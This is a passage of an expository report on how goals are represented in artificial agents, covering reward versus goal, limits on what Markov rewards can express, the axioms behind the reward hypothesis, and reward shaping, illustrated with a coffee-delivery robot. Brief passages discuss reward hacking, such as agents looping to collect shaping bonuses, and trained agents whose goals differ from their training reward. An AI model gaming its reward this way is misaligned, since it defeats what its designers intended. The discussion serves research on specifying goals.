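# Goal representations for artificial agents: what makes a goal usable, and what human goals teach about it

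## Goals, rewards and policies, and what a goal representation is asked to do

An artificial agent is a program or robot that observes its surroundings and chooses actions. To do anything in particular, it must be given a goal or a way of setting its own goals. The goal representation is the form a goal takes inside the machine. It can be a function that returns a number, a vector that encodes a target state, a logical formula, a short program or an English sentence. The choice matters because each form makes some things easy and leaves others out. For example, a robot that stores only a target position can steer towards it, but cannot represent the further requirement to be back before noon. Research on goal representations draws on reinforcement learning (the branch of machine learning in which agents learn by trial and error from numerical feedback), automated planning and logic, and the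 psychology of motivation.

In this report, a goal is a representation of something for the agent to reach, keep or avoid, and it directs what the agent does. People easily confuse a goal with the reward an agent receives or the policy it follows.

### An errand in an office

*Reward Machines* (2020) gives a small example that later papers keep reusing. A robot moves around an office building laid out as a grid, going up, down, left or right one square at a time. One square holds a coffee machine, another is an office, and some hold decorations, which break if the robot steps on them. The robot's task is to bring coffee to the office without stepping on the decorations. In *Sample-efficient Neuro-symbolic Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026), the decorations are plants.

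Reinforcement learning usually describes such an errand as a Markov decision process. Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020), in *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of agents that set their own goals, give the standard parts. There is a set of states, where a state describes the situation the agent is in, and a set of actions. A transition function T(s′ | s, a) gives the probability of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s, and a further distribution gives the chance of starting in each state. The last part is the reward function R(s, a, s′), which assigns a number to every transition. The number that reaches the agent at each step is the reward signal. A policy is a rule that maps what the agent observes to what it does, and learning means finding a policy that makes the total reward large. Since rewards arrive over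 time, the total usually gives less weight to later ones:

$$r_t + \gamma\, r_{t+1} + \gamma^2\, r_{t+2} + \gamma^3\, r_{t+3} + \dots$$

Here r_t is the reward the agent receives at step t, and γ, the discount factor, is a constant above 0 and at most 1. The sum is the discounted return from step t onwards. If γ is 0.9 and the robot receives 1 for delivering the coffee and 0 otherwise, a delivery on the tenth step is worth 0.9⁹, about 0.39, and one on the twentieth about 0.14. The robot therefore does better by hurrying, even though the description of the errand didn't mention speed. *Sample-efficient Neuro-symbolic Proximal Policy Optimization* makes this preference explicit by setting the reward on completion to 1 minus 0.9 times the share of permitted steps used. The value of a state is the return an agent can expect from there if it follows a given policy.

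A process is Markov when the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. A reward is Markov when it, too, depends only on the present state and action. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) follows a robot on a coffee errand. The robot starts on square (4, 6), steps left to the coffee machine on (3, 6), steps back, and goes down twice to the office on (4, 4), where it earns 1. A second robot that starts on the same square and goes straight down twice should earn nothing, because it has no coffee. Both robots make the same last move and end on the same square, so if the state records only position, no Markov reward can reward that move for the first robot and not for the second.

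One remedy is to put more into the state. The observation in *Sample-efficient Neuro-symbolic Proximal Policy Optimization* includes whether the robot is holding coffee, and with that the two arrivals look different. The plants call for another flag, for "has stepped on one already", unless a crushed plant ends the run. So whether the errand has a Markov reward depends partly on what the designer wrote into the state. (Markov rewards have limits of their own as well, which belong with the view that having a goal just means maximising reward.)

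### What stays the same when the coffee machine moves

Suppose the robot has learned the route, and then somebody moves the coffee machine to the far end of the corridor. If the robot follows its old policy, it now arrives at the office without coffee, so the policy must change. The rewards along the old route also change, from three zeros and a one to four zeros. The goal is still to have coffee in the office and the plants intact. A robot that holds this goal in a usable form can work out a new route once it finds out where the machine went, which it could not do from the old policy alone.

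Colas and colleagues make the same distinction. They reserve "task" for a whole decision process, including the building, and use "multi-goal reinforcement learning" for problems where only the reward function varies. In their terms, moving the coffee machine creates a new task with the same goal, and asking for the post instead of coffee creates a new goal in the same building.

The reward signal carries less information than either the goal or the reward function behind it. Colas and colleagues note that a traditional learning agent receives rewards for the transitions it experiences but has no access to the function that produces them. If a robot has only ever earned its reward of 1 by passing through square (3, 6), its evidence fits "deliver coffee" and "pass through (3, 6), then enter the office" equally well. The two goals require different behavior only after the coffee machine moves,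 which is roughly why psychologists change the rewards or the layout to tell a goal from a habit.

*Reward is not the optimization target* makes a stronger claim. It argues that in deep reinforcement learning, where the policy is a neural network, reward strengthens whatever computation led up to it, or "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". The trained agent will therefore probably not care about reward as such, and the paper denies that reward is a ranking of outcomes at all. This argument rests on the mechanics of training, not on experiments, and it contradicts the common view that an agent's goal is whatever its reward function rewards. A weaker claim is hard to dispute and is enough to keep reward and goal distinct. What a system is now directed at may differ from the rewards that trained it, so someone has to check whether the two match.

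### Definitions, and the lack of an agreed one

In 2008, the psychologists Elliot and Fryer defined a goal in general terms as a mental representation of a future object that an organism "is committed to approach or avoid". Both cognitive scientists and machine-learning researchers still start from this definition. Colas and colleagues infer from it that an organism without representations has no goals, that goal-directed behaviour looks ahead because the object lies in the future, and that the representation must affect behaviour because the organism is committed to the object. Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *Goals as reward-producing programs*, call the definition workable but simplified. Their main criticism of current models is that people's goals are much richer than the ones researchers usually study. One of their examples is a man who set out to park in every space of his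 supermarket's car park.

Colas and colleagues then translate the definition for machines by representing a goal as a pair, g = (z_g, R_g). Here z_g is a compact code for the goal, often a vector inside a neural network, and R_g is a goal-achievement function, which measures progress towards the goal. For the coffee robot, z_g might be a few bits that stand for "coffee, office, no plants", and R_g might return 1 on a clean delivery. One policy can take z_g as an extra input and act differently for each code. Colas and colleagues compare the code to a map, and say that it gets its meaning from both R_g, which defines what the world looks like on success, and the policy, which embodies what the agent must do to get there.

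The formal definition of a goal as a pair leaves out commitment. A robot could store a thousand such pairs and pursue none of them, and by that definition it would still have a thousand goals. This doesn't matter much to an engineer building a library of skills, for whom the pair is convenient because the agent can pick any code and practise it. But anyone who wants to know what a system is trying to do is mainly interested in commitment.

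*General agents contain world models* (2025) instead pairs a set of goal states with a temporal operator that fixes the time within which the agent should reach them. Its definition of a goal therefore includes time, which Colas and colleagues leave to the achievement function.

In *What's the Goal?*, a review aimed at research on depression and anxiety, Migó and Treadway (2026) find that researchers still disagree on how to define a goal operationally. The coffee errand shows how much the definitions they collect differ. If a goal is a desired state, the robot's goal is coffee in the office. If it is a reward function, the goal is the rule that rewards clean deliveries. Other researchers identify a goal with a sub-policy that runs over many steps, which would make it the fetching routine itself, or with something like a habit that behaviour settles into. Others define it as a task set, roughly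 the configuration of attention and responses that a task calls for. The sub-policy and habit definitions seem to have a serious drawback, because they remove the distinction between goal and policy, so moving the coffee machine changes the robot's goal.

Migó and Treadway care about this because, in an experiment, a volunteer who privately aims to avoid embarrassing mistakes may make the same choices as one who learns poorly from rewards. A model built on the assumption that everyone pursues the researcher's goal cannot distinguish the two, so a researcher using it may infer a learning deficit where there is only a different goal. They say people do broadly agree that a goal constrains which outcomes count as valuable, which states and actions are relevant, and how far ahead to look.

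### Reaching, keeping, avoiding

Elliot and Fryer's definition mentions approach and avoidance. Engineers usually want more verbs. Dhakan, Merrick and colleagues (2018), in *Intrinsic Rewards for Maintenance, Approach, Avoidance, and Achievement Goal Types*, wrote a general-purpose reward function for each of the four types in their title. All four use a distance d between where the agent is and a goal G, a threshold ρ, and two payments, a higher one σ and a lower one φ:

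- For maintenance, the agent gets σ whenever d(S_t, G) < ρ, that is, whenever it is close enough to the desired state, for as long as it stays there.
- For approach, it gets σ whenever it is closer than it was a step ago but still outside the threshold.
- For avoidance, it gets σ whenever it is further away than it was a step ago, provided it was outside the threshold to begin with.
- For achievement, G describes a change and not a state, and the agent gets σ when the difference between two successive states comes close enough to that change.

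They tried these on a simulated wheeled robot in a walled arena, with ten trials of 25,000 steps for each goal. They used the same twelve target states first as things to maintain, then to approach, then to avoid. One target amounted to "stopped, with an obstacle behind". The robot never achieved this as a maintenance goal, because in an arena five metres across it was hardly ever near a wall at the right angle. When the same state was an approach goal, the robot earned the higher reward on about 37% of steps. As an avoidance goal, it was trivial. Another target, an artefact of the clustering method that generated the goals, was a combination of sensor readings that the robot probably could not get in any position. With this as an approach goal, the robot also earned the higher reward on about 37% of steps.

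So a target state is a goal only once something specifies what the agent should do about it. The experiment also shows that measuring progress can mislead, since the reward for getting closer was just as high when the robot could not reach the target.

The coffee errand combines several types of goal. Delivering the coffee is an achievement goal, and "keep the cup upright" would be a maintenance goal. Sparing the plants is an avoidance goal, though not quite in Dhakan and colleagues' sense, because their function rewards moving away, whereas the errand allows the robot to walk right next to a plant. These goals differ in when we can tell whether the robot has succeeded. It achieves delivery at a definite moment, and until then it has merely not succeeded yet. It fails to spare the plants at the moment it harms one, and we can be certain it has spared them only when the errand is over.

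### Form and meaning

In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) borrow a distinction from linguistics that applies to all of these definitions. An active sentence and its passive counterpart differ in form but can report the same event. Abel and Ho argue that a goal likewise has a form, which is the way it is written and the rules for joining its parts, and a meaning, which is what the form refers to. In their reinforcement-learning case, the meaning is a preference over policies, which specifies which ways of behaving are better than others.

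Rewards then fall on the side of form, which is not where most people would put them. What does a reward of 7 mean? By itself, nothing. Abel and Ho lean here on a classical result of von Neumann and Morgenstern, who showed that if a utility function u captures someone's preferences over gambles, then so does any function a·u + b with a greater than zero. The particular numbers carry no information beyond the ordering they produce. If the coffee robot earns 100 for a delivery in place of 1, and 0 otherwise as before, it has the same goal in different notation. (Some care is needed with b when rewards arrive step by step. Add 1 to every step's reward, let the run end at delivery, and the robot may do better by never delivering.)

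The simplest kind of preference divides policies into acceptable and unacceptable. For the errand, a policy is acceptable if it delivers coffee and spares the plants, and unacceptable otherwise. We can then ask precisely whether a given form of goal can represent that division. The expressivity of a form of goal is the range of distinctions between good and bad behaviour that it can represent.

Forms of a goal that have the same meaning can still differ in how easy they are to use. Abel and Ho give the example of "eat out less" and "cook at home more". The two rank behaviour in nearly the same way, but the second is easier to plan from because a cook can start with one dish, while someone avoiding restaurants has many to consider. Changing a goal's form can also unintentionally change its meaning. Suppose a designer gives the coffee robot a small bonus for each step towards the machine. The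 robot can then collect bonuses forever by repeatedly stepping away and back. Abel and Ho's solution, taken from a result of Ng and colleagues (1999), is to add a matching penalty for moving away, so that a round trip earns no net reward after accounting for discounting. The bonus then speeds up learning without changing which behaviour is best.

Abel and Ho speculate that any account of goals that relates to experience can be expressed as some kind of preference relation. Migó and Treadway describe as common ground the idea that a goal helps determine which states and actions an agent represents at all. If so, a ranking of policies over a fixed set of states and actions leaves out part of what a goal does, which is a reason to doubt Abel and Ho's claim. Abel and Ho discuss this effect with the example of a driver planning a route, who can leave bicycle paths off a mental map. But they treat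 the map as a separate representation that interacts with the goal. Whether it is better to treat the map as separate or as part of the goal is still an open question.

### Seven tests

In *Toward Complex and Structured Goals in Reinforcement Learning*, Davidson and Gureckis (2024) objected to folding every goal directly into a reward function, for the sake of both people who have to specify goals to machines and agents that invent their own. They argued that a good goal representation needs certain key features, and made a proposal meant to supply them. Other authors have set their own requirements, which overlap considerably. Combining these requirements gives seven questions to ask about any candidate representation.

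1. *Can the agent judge success, and progress on the way?* Colas and colleagues make this half of their definition. Davidson and colleagues want a goal that a computer can run on a record of behaviour to get a score, partial success included. A reward of 1 on delivery passes for success and fails for progress, since a robot with a full cup halfway down the corridor has earned exactly as much as one that never left. Grounding is the usual name for the link between goal and observation that makes such judgements possible.

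2. *Can it guide action in a situation nobody planned for?* This is close to the first of two properties that Abel and Ho regard as central, that goals control rational behaviour. Someone who aims to avoid injury and then learns that stretching helps will start stretching, with no change to the goal. "Coffee in the office" passes once the robot has a way to plan. A memorised route fails.

3. *Can it combine with other goals?* Abel and Ho's second property is compositionality, which means that the meaning of a complex goal follows from its parts and how they are joined. "Run the marathon" and "avoid injury" make a third goal that anyone who grasps the two will understand. Davidson and colleagues ask for the same thing so that agents can reuse pieces of old goals in new ones. When they had people invent games in a simulated child's bedroom, the five commonest building blocks accounted for nearly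 half of all the structure in the games.

4. *Can it concern order and duration?* "Coffee first, then the office" is already a goal about order. Yalcinkaya, Lauffer and colleagues, in *Compositional Automata Embeddings for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, fault target states on this ground, and *General agents contain world models* turns to temporal logic for sequences of sub-goals. Davidson and colleagues include words such as "then" and "until" in the language of their programs.

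5. *Can it leave details open?* *Causality in the human niche* (2025) points out that to satisfy hunger it hardly matters what one eats, or where, and that a cook can buy the ingredients in any order. A photograph of the finished scene does badly here, because it fixes the position of every chair. Colas and colleagues give "find a red object or a wooden one" as a goal that language can state.

6. *Can one agent communicate it to another, or infer it from behaviour?* Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *Goal Inference using Reward-Producing Programs in a Novel Physics Environment*, begin with a child who makes up a game, explains the rules, and at once has playmates. They also turn inference into a calculation. Given several candidate goals and some recorded shots in a ball-launching game, they work out how probable each shot would be for a player pursuing each goal, multiply the probabilities,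 and choose the goal with the largest product. The method needs a representation from which one can derive behaviour, so it leans on the second test.

7. *Can the agent revise it?* The definitions above are nearly silent about this. The physics-game paper asks that people be able to suggest variations on a goal. Migó and Treadway supply the strongest motive, though in human patients: someone who aims at complete certainty about a past event can go on thinking indefinitely, and the trouble lies in the goal and not in the thinking. A robot that keeps searching for a coffee machine that has left the building has a simpler version of the same problem.

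These tests help identify the drawbacks of a form of goal representation, but something need not pass them all to count as a goal. Abel and Ho state in a footnote that even their two properties, which motivate most formal accounts, are not meant as necessary and sufficient conditions. A thermostat's set temperature passes the first and last tests, though a person does the revising, and it does poorly on order and duration. It would be odd to say that the thermostat has therefore been given no goal in any sense.

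These requirements conflict. Yalcinkaya and colleagues reject natural language because it is ambiguous. The looseness of "a nice cup of coffee" makes the goal hard to score, but it also leaves details open, and nearly everyone can understand the phrase. In Abel and Ho's comparison of eleven goal languages, Markov reward is among the least expressive, but standard planning algorithms run on it efficiently. Reward-producing programs can express more, including time and composition, but the table describes what one can conveniently do with them only as "Diverse".

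## The view that a goal is a reward to be maximised

Most of reinforcement learning runs on Markov reward, one of the least expressive forms in Abel and Ho's comparison. Richard Sutton, a founder of the field, stated the assumption behind this practice in 2004 as the reward hypothesis: "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" comes down to maximising the expected total of a single number that the agent receives step by step. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, set this beside John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. If both claims hold, solving reinforcement learning is enough to build artificial intelligence, whatever the goals turn out to be. (Silver and colleagues' later hypothesis that "reward is enough" is about where intelligence comes from, not about what a goal is.)

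### What a single number buys

A single reward scale lets an agent weigh outcomes that have nothing else in common. Suppose the coffee robot receives a reward of 1 for a delivery and a penalty of p for each plant it crushes, with a discount factor of 0.9. A four-step route runs over a plant on its second step, and an eight-step route avoids it. The short route is worth 0.729 − 0.9p and the long one 0.478, so the robot takes the long route if p is above about 0.28. The designer doesn't need a separate rule for a longer detour or a second plant, because the same reward and penalty determine the robot's choice in those cases too.

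Numbers that add up also make planning cheap. Dynamic programming is a family of methods that break a long decision into single steps, and its basic version, value iteration, starts from any guess V₀ at the value of each state and repeatedly applies

$$V_{n+1}(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s, a)\,\big[R(s, a, s') + \gamma V_n(s')\big]$$

In words, the value of a state is the highest available sum of the next reward and the discounted value of the state that follows. Each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so when γ is 0.9, 44 sweeps leave less than 1% of the original error. The method never compares whole routes, which usually far outnumber the states. Every finite Markov decision process has at least one optimal policy that depends only on the present state, so an agent with a Markov reward can act optimally without considering its past.

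The deeper argument comes from von Neumann and Morgenstern. Their theorem covers anyone whose preferences over gambles meet four conditions, or axioms. For such a person there is a utility function u, and one gamble is preferable to another exactly when its expected utility is higher. Bowling and colleagues turn u into a reward in one line. If h is the history so far and t is the next step, pay the agent

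$$r(t; h) = u(h \cdot t) - u(h)$$

where h·t is the history with t added at the end. These payments add up to the utility of the whole history (counting the empty history as zero), so an agent that maximises their expected total acts on exactly the original preferences. Anyone who accepts the four axioms therefore has to accept some version of the reward hypothesis. But this reward depends on everything that has happened so far, whereas value iteration needs a Markov reward. Most of the dispute is about that gap.

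### The errand as a reward function

For the coffee errand, the flag for holding coffee closes the gap. Call the flag h, 1 with coffee and 0 without, so that the state is a pair (square, h), and leave the plants aside. The reward function is then

$$R(s, a, s') = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } h = 1 \text{ and } s' \text{ is the office} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The square (4, 5) is directly above the office. If the robot is there with coffee, it should go down, and the state is worth 1. Without coffee, going down is a mistake, because the robot needs two steps to reach the machine at (3, 6) and three more to reach the office. That state is worth 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. If the designer drops the flag h from the state, the square must have a single value and a single best action, which can't be right both with and without coffee. So both the policy and the reward depend on h.

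### Two states, two actions

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) uses two characters to make precise the question of whether every goal can be expressed as a Markov reward once the state is defined. Alice knows what she wants, and Bob is a learning agent who maximises whatever reward she gives him. In the simplest version, Alice sorts all of Bob's possible policies into acceptable and unacceptable. A reward function expresses her goal if every acceptable policy has a higher value, from the starting state, than every unacceptable one.

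The counterexample needs only two states, s₀ and s₁, and two actions, a₁ and a₂. Alice wants Bob to choose different actions in the two states and doesn't care which action he takes in which state. Let πᵢⱼ be the policy that takes aᵢ in s₀ and aⱼ in s₁. Alice accepts π₁₂ and π₂₁ but not π₁₁ or π₂₂.

The proof is easiest when the action has no effect on which state comes next. Bob then visits the states equally often under every policy. Let d₀ and d₁ be the discounted numbers of visits, meaning that a visit at step t counts γᵗ. The value of a policy is its reward in each state times the visits there:

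$$V_{ij} = d_0\, R(s_0, a_i) + d_1\, R(s_1, a_j)$$

Add up the values of the two acceptable policies. Between them they use each action once in each state, and so do the two unacceptable ones:

$$V_{12} + V_{21} = d_0\,[R(s_0,a_1) + R(s_0,a_2)] + d_1\,[R(s_1,a_1) + R(s_1,a_2)] = V_{11} + V_{22}$$

If both acceptable policies had higher values than both unacceptable ones, the left side would exceed the right. It can't, so no Markov reward expresses the goal. For example, if the states alternate and γ is 0.9, d₀ is about 5.26 and d₁ is about 4.74. If Alice gives a reward of 1 for a₁ in s₀ and 1 for a₂ in s₁, then π₁₂ has a value of 10, but π₂₁ has a value of 0, which is lower than that of either unacceptable policy (5.26 and 4.74).

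Abel and colleagues show that the example holds for any choice of transitions and any discount factor. A step in another of their proofs explains why. If a policy is not the best one, changing its action in some single state gives a policy at least as good. Repeating such changes leads from any acceptable policy to a best one without the value ever falling, so every policy on the way must be acceptable too. It must therefore be possible to move between any two acceptable policies by changing one state's action at a time, without passing through an unacceptable one. This is impossible for π₁₂ and π₂₁, which differ in both states, because every path between them includes an unacceptable policy. The same argument rules out "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state is only a position, because the four acceptable policies, one per direction, differ from one another in every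 state.

Because a policy's value is a weighted sum of rewards, each requirement that one policy beat another is a linear inequality. A standard linear-programming solver can find a suitable reward, or show that none exists, in time polynomial in the problem's size. Abel and colleagues ran this test on random sets of acceptable policies, 200 for each setting, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no Markov reward, and the share that had one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. The experiment shows that inexpressible sets are common and not limited to one constructed example. Random sets are a poor guide to what people want, however, because most of them correspond to no purpose anybody has.

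### The reply from memory, and its price

A defender of the hypothesis will say that Alice left something out of the state. Suppose the two states alternate, and Alice adds Bob's last action to the state. She gives a reward of 1 whenever his new action differs from his last one. Bob then receives 1 at every step after the first under π₁₂ or π₂₁, and nothing under π₁₁ or π₂₂. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (Extended Abstract)* similarly treats the inexpressible cases as diagnostic. If the solver finds no reward, the designer learns that the state may be missing something the task depends on.

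In *Rewarding Behaviors*, the designer attaches rewards to temporal-logic formulas about the past, and an algorithm works out what memory to add to the state so that the rewards become Markov. Reward machines supply memory in a similar way, through a small automaton.

Adding memory to the state makes the problem larger. Each yes-or-no fact that the state records can double the number of states, so a building with 100 squares has up to 400 states once it includes a coffee flag and a crushed-plant flag. Recording the whole history is impractical, because four actions allow over a trillion sequences of just twenty moves. For this reason, Abel and colleagues doubt that rewards on whole histories are a reasonable target for learning. The designer therefore has to work out what the goal depends on, and choose what to record, before assigning any rewards. In the two-state example, the record of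 the last action seems to capture nearly all of the goal. A larger state also allows new policies and new ways to sort them, and Abel and colleagues suspect that inexpressible sets of policies exist for any environment with more than one state and more than one action. Adding memory can thus make particular goals expressible, but it does not make the hypothesis true of every goal one could define.

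### The five axioms

Bowling and colleagues asked exactly which goals have a Markov reward. They treat a goal as a preference between probability distributions over finite histories of observations and actions, without reference to a particular environment. This definition rules out a less interesting counterexample from Abel and colleagues, in which the acceptable and unacceptable policies differ only in a state that the agent never reaches. Those policies produce identical histories, so it is reasonable to say that no goal could favour one over the other. Bowling and colleagues prove that a preference has a Markov reward if and only if it satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms and one new one.

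| Axiom | Requirement | A goal that can break it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two prospects, one is better or they tie | "Be happy and be just", if the two values are not comparable |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C | "Do what the majority wants" |
| Independence | Mixing A and B with the same chance of C leaves their order unchanged | "Deliver as much as possible within an average budget" |
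| Continuity | If A beats B and B beats C, some gamble between A and C exactly matches B | "Plants first, then coffee" |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting the same step before two futures only rescales the gap between them | "Choose different actions in the two states" |

The new axiom, temporal γ-indifference, is the one that makes the reward Markov. Take two possible futures, A and B, and put the same step t in front of both. In terms of utilities, the axiom says

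$$u(t \cdot A) - u(t \cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,\big[u(A) - u(B)\big]$$

where γ(t) is a number from 0 to 1 that depends only on t. Bowling and colleagues phrase it as indifference between gambles, so that it doesn't presuppose utilities. When γ(t) is 1, for instance, a coin flip between "t, then A" and plain B must be exactly as good as a coin flip between "t, then B" and plain A. The agent has to go through t with the same probability either way, and it must not care which future t delays.

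Alice's goal fails this test. Let A be "take a₂ in s₁" and B be "take a₁ in s₁". A is better after a₁ in s₀, and B is better after a₂ in s₀. Under the test, both rankings must come from the same difference, u(A) − u(B), multiplied by a non-negative number, which cannot reverse its sign.

If all five axioms hold, utility obeys the rule

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

which is a discounted sum of Markov rewards. The discount may vary from step to step, and this lets the theorem cover tasks that end, tasks that continue forever, and average reward. *Leveraging Structure to Represent Tasks in Sequential Decision Making*, a Toronto thesis, reaches a related conclusion from axioms of its own, that a general-purpose reward should allow time preference to be a function and not one fixed constant. Designers may rescale r but, as the coffee robot showed earlier, may not add a constant to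 it.

### Ordinary goals that break an axiom

The axioms look mild, but some everyday goals violate them.

Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, question completeness with an example from ethics. A person may have no common measure for a walk on the beach and a breakfast, which is different from finding them equally good. A reward function must still give each a number. Abel and colleagues don't reject reward for this reason, and ask only that designers know what they give up by choosing it.

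Transitivity fails easily when a goal combines several people's preferences. Three colleagues can rank coffee, tea and cocoa so that one majority prefers coffee to tea, another prefers tea to cocoa, and a third prefers cocoa to coffee. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) uses three responses to a prompt to show why no single reward can fit such pooled comparisons. The differences in reward between each response and the next in the cycle must add up to zero, so they cannot all be positive. A more detailed representation of the responses doesn't help, because the conflict is in the preferences.

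Budgets violate independence. Bowling and colleagues show this for constrained decision processes, where an agent maximises one total while keeping the average of another above a limit. Suppose the coffee robot must deliver as many cups as it can without overspending on average. Plan A delivers one cup and breaks even. Plan B delivers three but overspends by 1, so A is better. Plan C delivers nothing and saves 1. An equal mixture of A and C delivers half a cup on average, while an equal mixture of B and C delivers one and a half and breaks even. Both mixtures are within budget, so the one with B is better.

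A strict priority, or lexicographic goal, violates continuity. If sparing the plants comes first and coffee only breaks ties, then any chance of a crushed plant, however small, is worse than a safe run without coffee. No gamble between "coffee, plants safe" and "plant crushed" is therefore exactly as good as "no coffee, plants safe". A defender of the reward view can correctly reply that, in a fixed, finite building, some penalty for crushing a plant is large enough to put the policies in the right order, because there are only finitely many deterministic ones. But how large the penalty must be depends on the building, so the penalty alone doesn't specify the goal.

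Limits on risk are harder to classify. In one of Bowling and colleagues' examples, an agent first receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses to receive another 0 or 1. It tries to maximise its average total minus λ times the variance. If it always chooses 1, its total averages 1.5 with a variance of 0.25. If it always chooses the opposite of what it first received, its total is always 1, which is better whenever λ is above 2. The best policy depends on the earlier reward, so no Markov reward on the original state can produce it. Bowling and colleagues trace this to a violation of temporal γ-indifference and fix it by adding the earlier reward to the state. This recovers the best policy, but not the ranking behind it. With λ at 3, a guaranteed cup scores 1 and no cup scores 0, but an even chance of a cup scores 0.5 − 0.75, which is worse than no cup. That violates independence, and adding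 memory to the state does not change this. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan also attribute the exclusion of risk-sensitive goals to independence. They cite a paradox that the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953, in which people prefer certainty in a way that no expected utility can reproduce.

Using several numbers instead of one avoids many of these problems. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, proves that every non-degenerate set of deterministic policies has a multidimensional Markov reward that characterises it. For the two-state goal, the reward could be a discounted count of each action, with both counts required to be at least 4. With the numbers used earlier, each acceptable policy scores 5.26 on one count and 4.74 on the other, while each unacceptable policy scores 10 and 0. Bowling and colleagues point out that this extra expressivity always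 requires giving up an axiom.

Abel and Ho's table of goal languages shows the same trade-off. It rates risk-sensitive, constrained and lexicographic goals as more expressive than Markov reward, along with satisficing, which means settling for good enough. But it lists what satisficing makes easy to compute as "Unknown". The table rates distributional reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns how likely each possible return is, as no more expressive than Markov reward. This is correct as long as the agent then averages those returns.

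### Goals about the spread of returns

Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, studied what becomes possible if the agent does something else with the distribution. They add to the state a single running quantity called stock, which tracks the reward collected so far:

$$c_{t+1} = \frac{c_t + r_{t+1}}{\gamma}$$

Without discounting, the stock is its starting value plus all the rewards to date. Suppose an agent should collect exactly three apples, so that more is not always better. It can start with a stock of −3, receive a reward of 1 for each apple, and be trained to finish with a stock as close to zero as possible. If it starts from −2 instead, the same trained agent collects two. Under the usual approach, each target number would need its own reward function and a running count of apples. In the Atari game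 Pong, the researchers used a stock to train one agent that could reach various specified scores.

Without stock, and in tasks of limited length with no discounting, dynamic programming can optimise only the average of the return or of an exponential function of it. With stock, it can optimise the average of any function of the return. Such goals satisfy the original four axioms, so only the requirement of Markov reward ruled them out, and one running total is much easier to track than a full history. Conditional value-at-risk, the average over the worst 5% of outcomes, for example, is not the average of a function of the return. Ávila Pires and colleagues handle it by searching over starting stocks, each of which gives an ordinary problem.

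When rewards are discounted over an unlimited future, an algorithm that picks a best next step each time may never achieve its goal. Suppose an agent can either wait or collect 1 and stop, and its goal is to maximise the probability that its total is above zero. Waiting one more step never lowers that probability, because the agent can still collect later, so the algorithm may wait forever and end with nothing. Ávila Pires and colleagues prove that their methods work in this setting if small changes in the return make only small differences to the objective and if discounting leaves preferences in the same order. The distance from a target meets both conditions, but a hard threshold fails the first.

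### Shaping, and the runner who backslides

Shaping means paying an agent for progress along the way, like the bonus that the coffee robot could collect forever. Abel and Ho's own example is a runner who wants to finish the Boston marathon in under four hours and, to stay motivated, also aims to beat yesterday's time. Suppose the runner is either slow or fast. Training turns slow into fast and earns a bonus of 1. When fast, the runner can race, which earns 2 and ends the matter, or slack off and become slow again, which earns 0. With γ at 0.9, training and then racing is worth 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8. Training and slacking off in turn, forever, is worth

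$$1 + 0.9^2 + 0.9^4 + \dots = \frac{1}{1 - 0.81} \approx 5.26$$

so the best plan under this reward is never to run the marathon.

Ng and colleagues' matching penalty follows from a formula, known as potential-based shaping. The designer assigns each state a potential Φ, which measures how promising it is, and pays only for changes in it:

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Let Φ be 1 when the runner is fast and 0 otherwise, including after the race. Training now earns a bonus of 0.9, and slacking off brings a penalty of 1. The penalty comes one step later, so it is discounted to 0.9 and cancels the bonus, making the cycle worth 0. Racing earns 2 − 1 = 1, so training then racing is worth 0.9 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.8, the same as without the bonuses. Along any path, the potentials cancel except for −Φ of the starting state, which is the same for every policy. The bonuses therefore leave the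 order of the policies unchanged while encouraging the runner on the first day.

### Hard to read, reuse and combine

A reward function can express a goal perfectly and still be an awkward thing to work with, which is a large part of Davidson and Gureckis's objection to it. A penalty of 0.3 per plant looks like a rule against stepping on plants. In the example above it actually means that the robot will go four steps out of its way to spare one, and with a longer detour it would crush the plant. Nobody can see this from the number without doing the sum. Abel and colleagues quote Littman and others on the difficulty of "putting a meaningful dollar figure on scuffing a wall or dropping a clean fork". *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) goes further and takes it as given that the designer's true reward is too complex to write down exactly, so that agents in practice optimise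 an approximation. (Whether a trained agent then adopts even the approximation as its own goal is a separate problem.)

Rewards can be hard to reuse across environments. Abel and colleagues prove that a goal can have a Markov reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them, even when the environments have the same states and actions. So Alice may have to know which building Bob will work in before she can write his reward. The Toronto thesis finds that an agent with several objectives may need a non-Markov reward to specify their combination precisely, even if each objective has its own Markov reward.

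Defenders answer that these are faults of how people write rewards. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) starts from a description of the task and helps the designer work out which outcomes matter. It then selects a small set of reward terms that covers those outcomes, and narrows down the weights by having the designer choose between pairs of results. The terms come from stated objectives rather than intermediate behaviour, which the paper treats as a source of reward hacking, where an agent collects reward without doing what its designer wanted. The result is a weighted sum of named terms, which is easier to read than a table of numbers. But the weights are still exchange rates, so strict priorities and average budgets are as hard to state as before.

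Another defence does not require the reward to be readable. Abel and colleagues suggest that reward is a way for Alice to convey a task to Bob, not a definition of the task. Alice can think in terms of acceptable policies, or in any other form she likes, and have an algorithm produce the numbers, much as a programmer has a compiler produce machine code. This seems the most defensible version of the view, although it implies that the goal itself is in the form Alice started from, not in the reward.

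## The view that a goal is a target state given to a general policy

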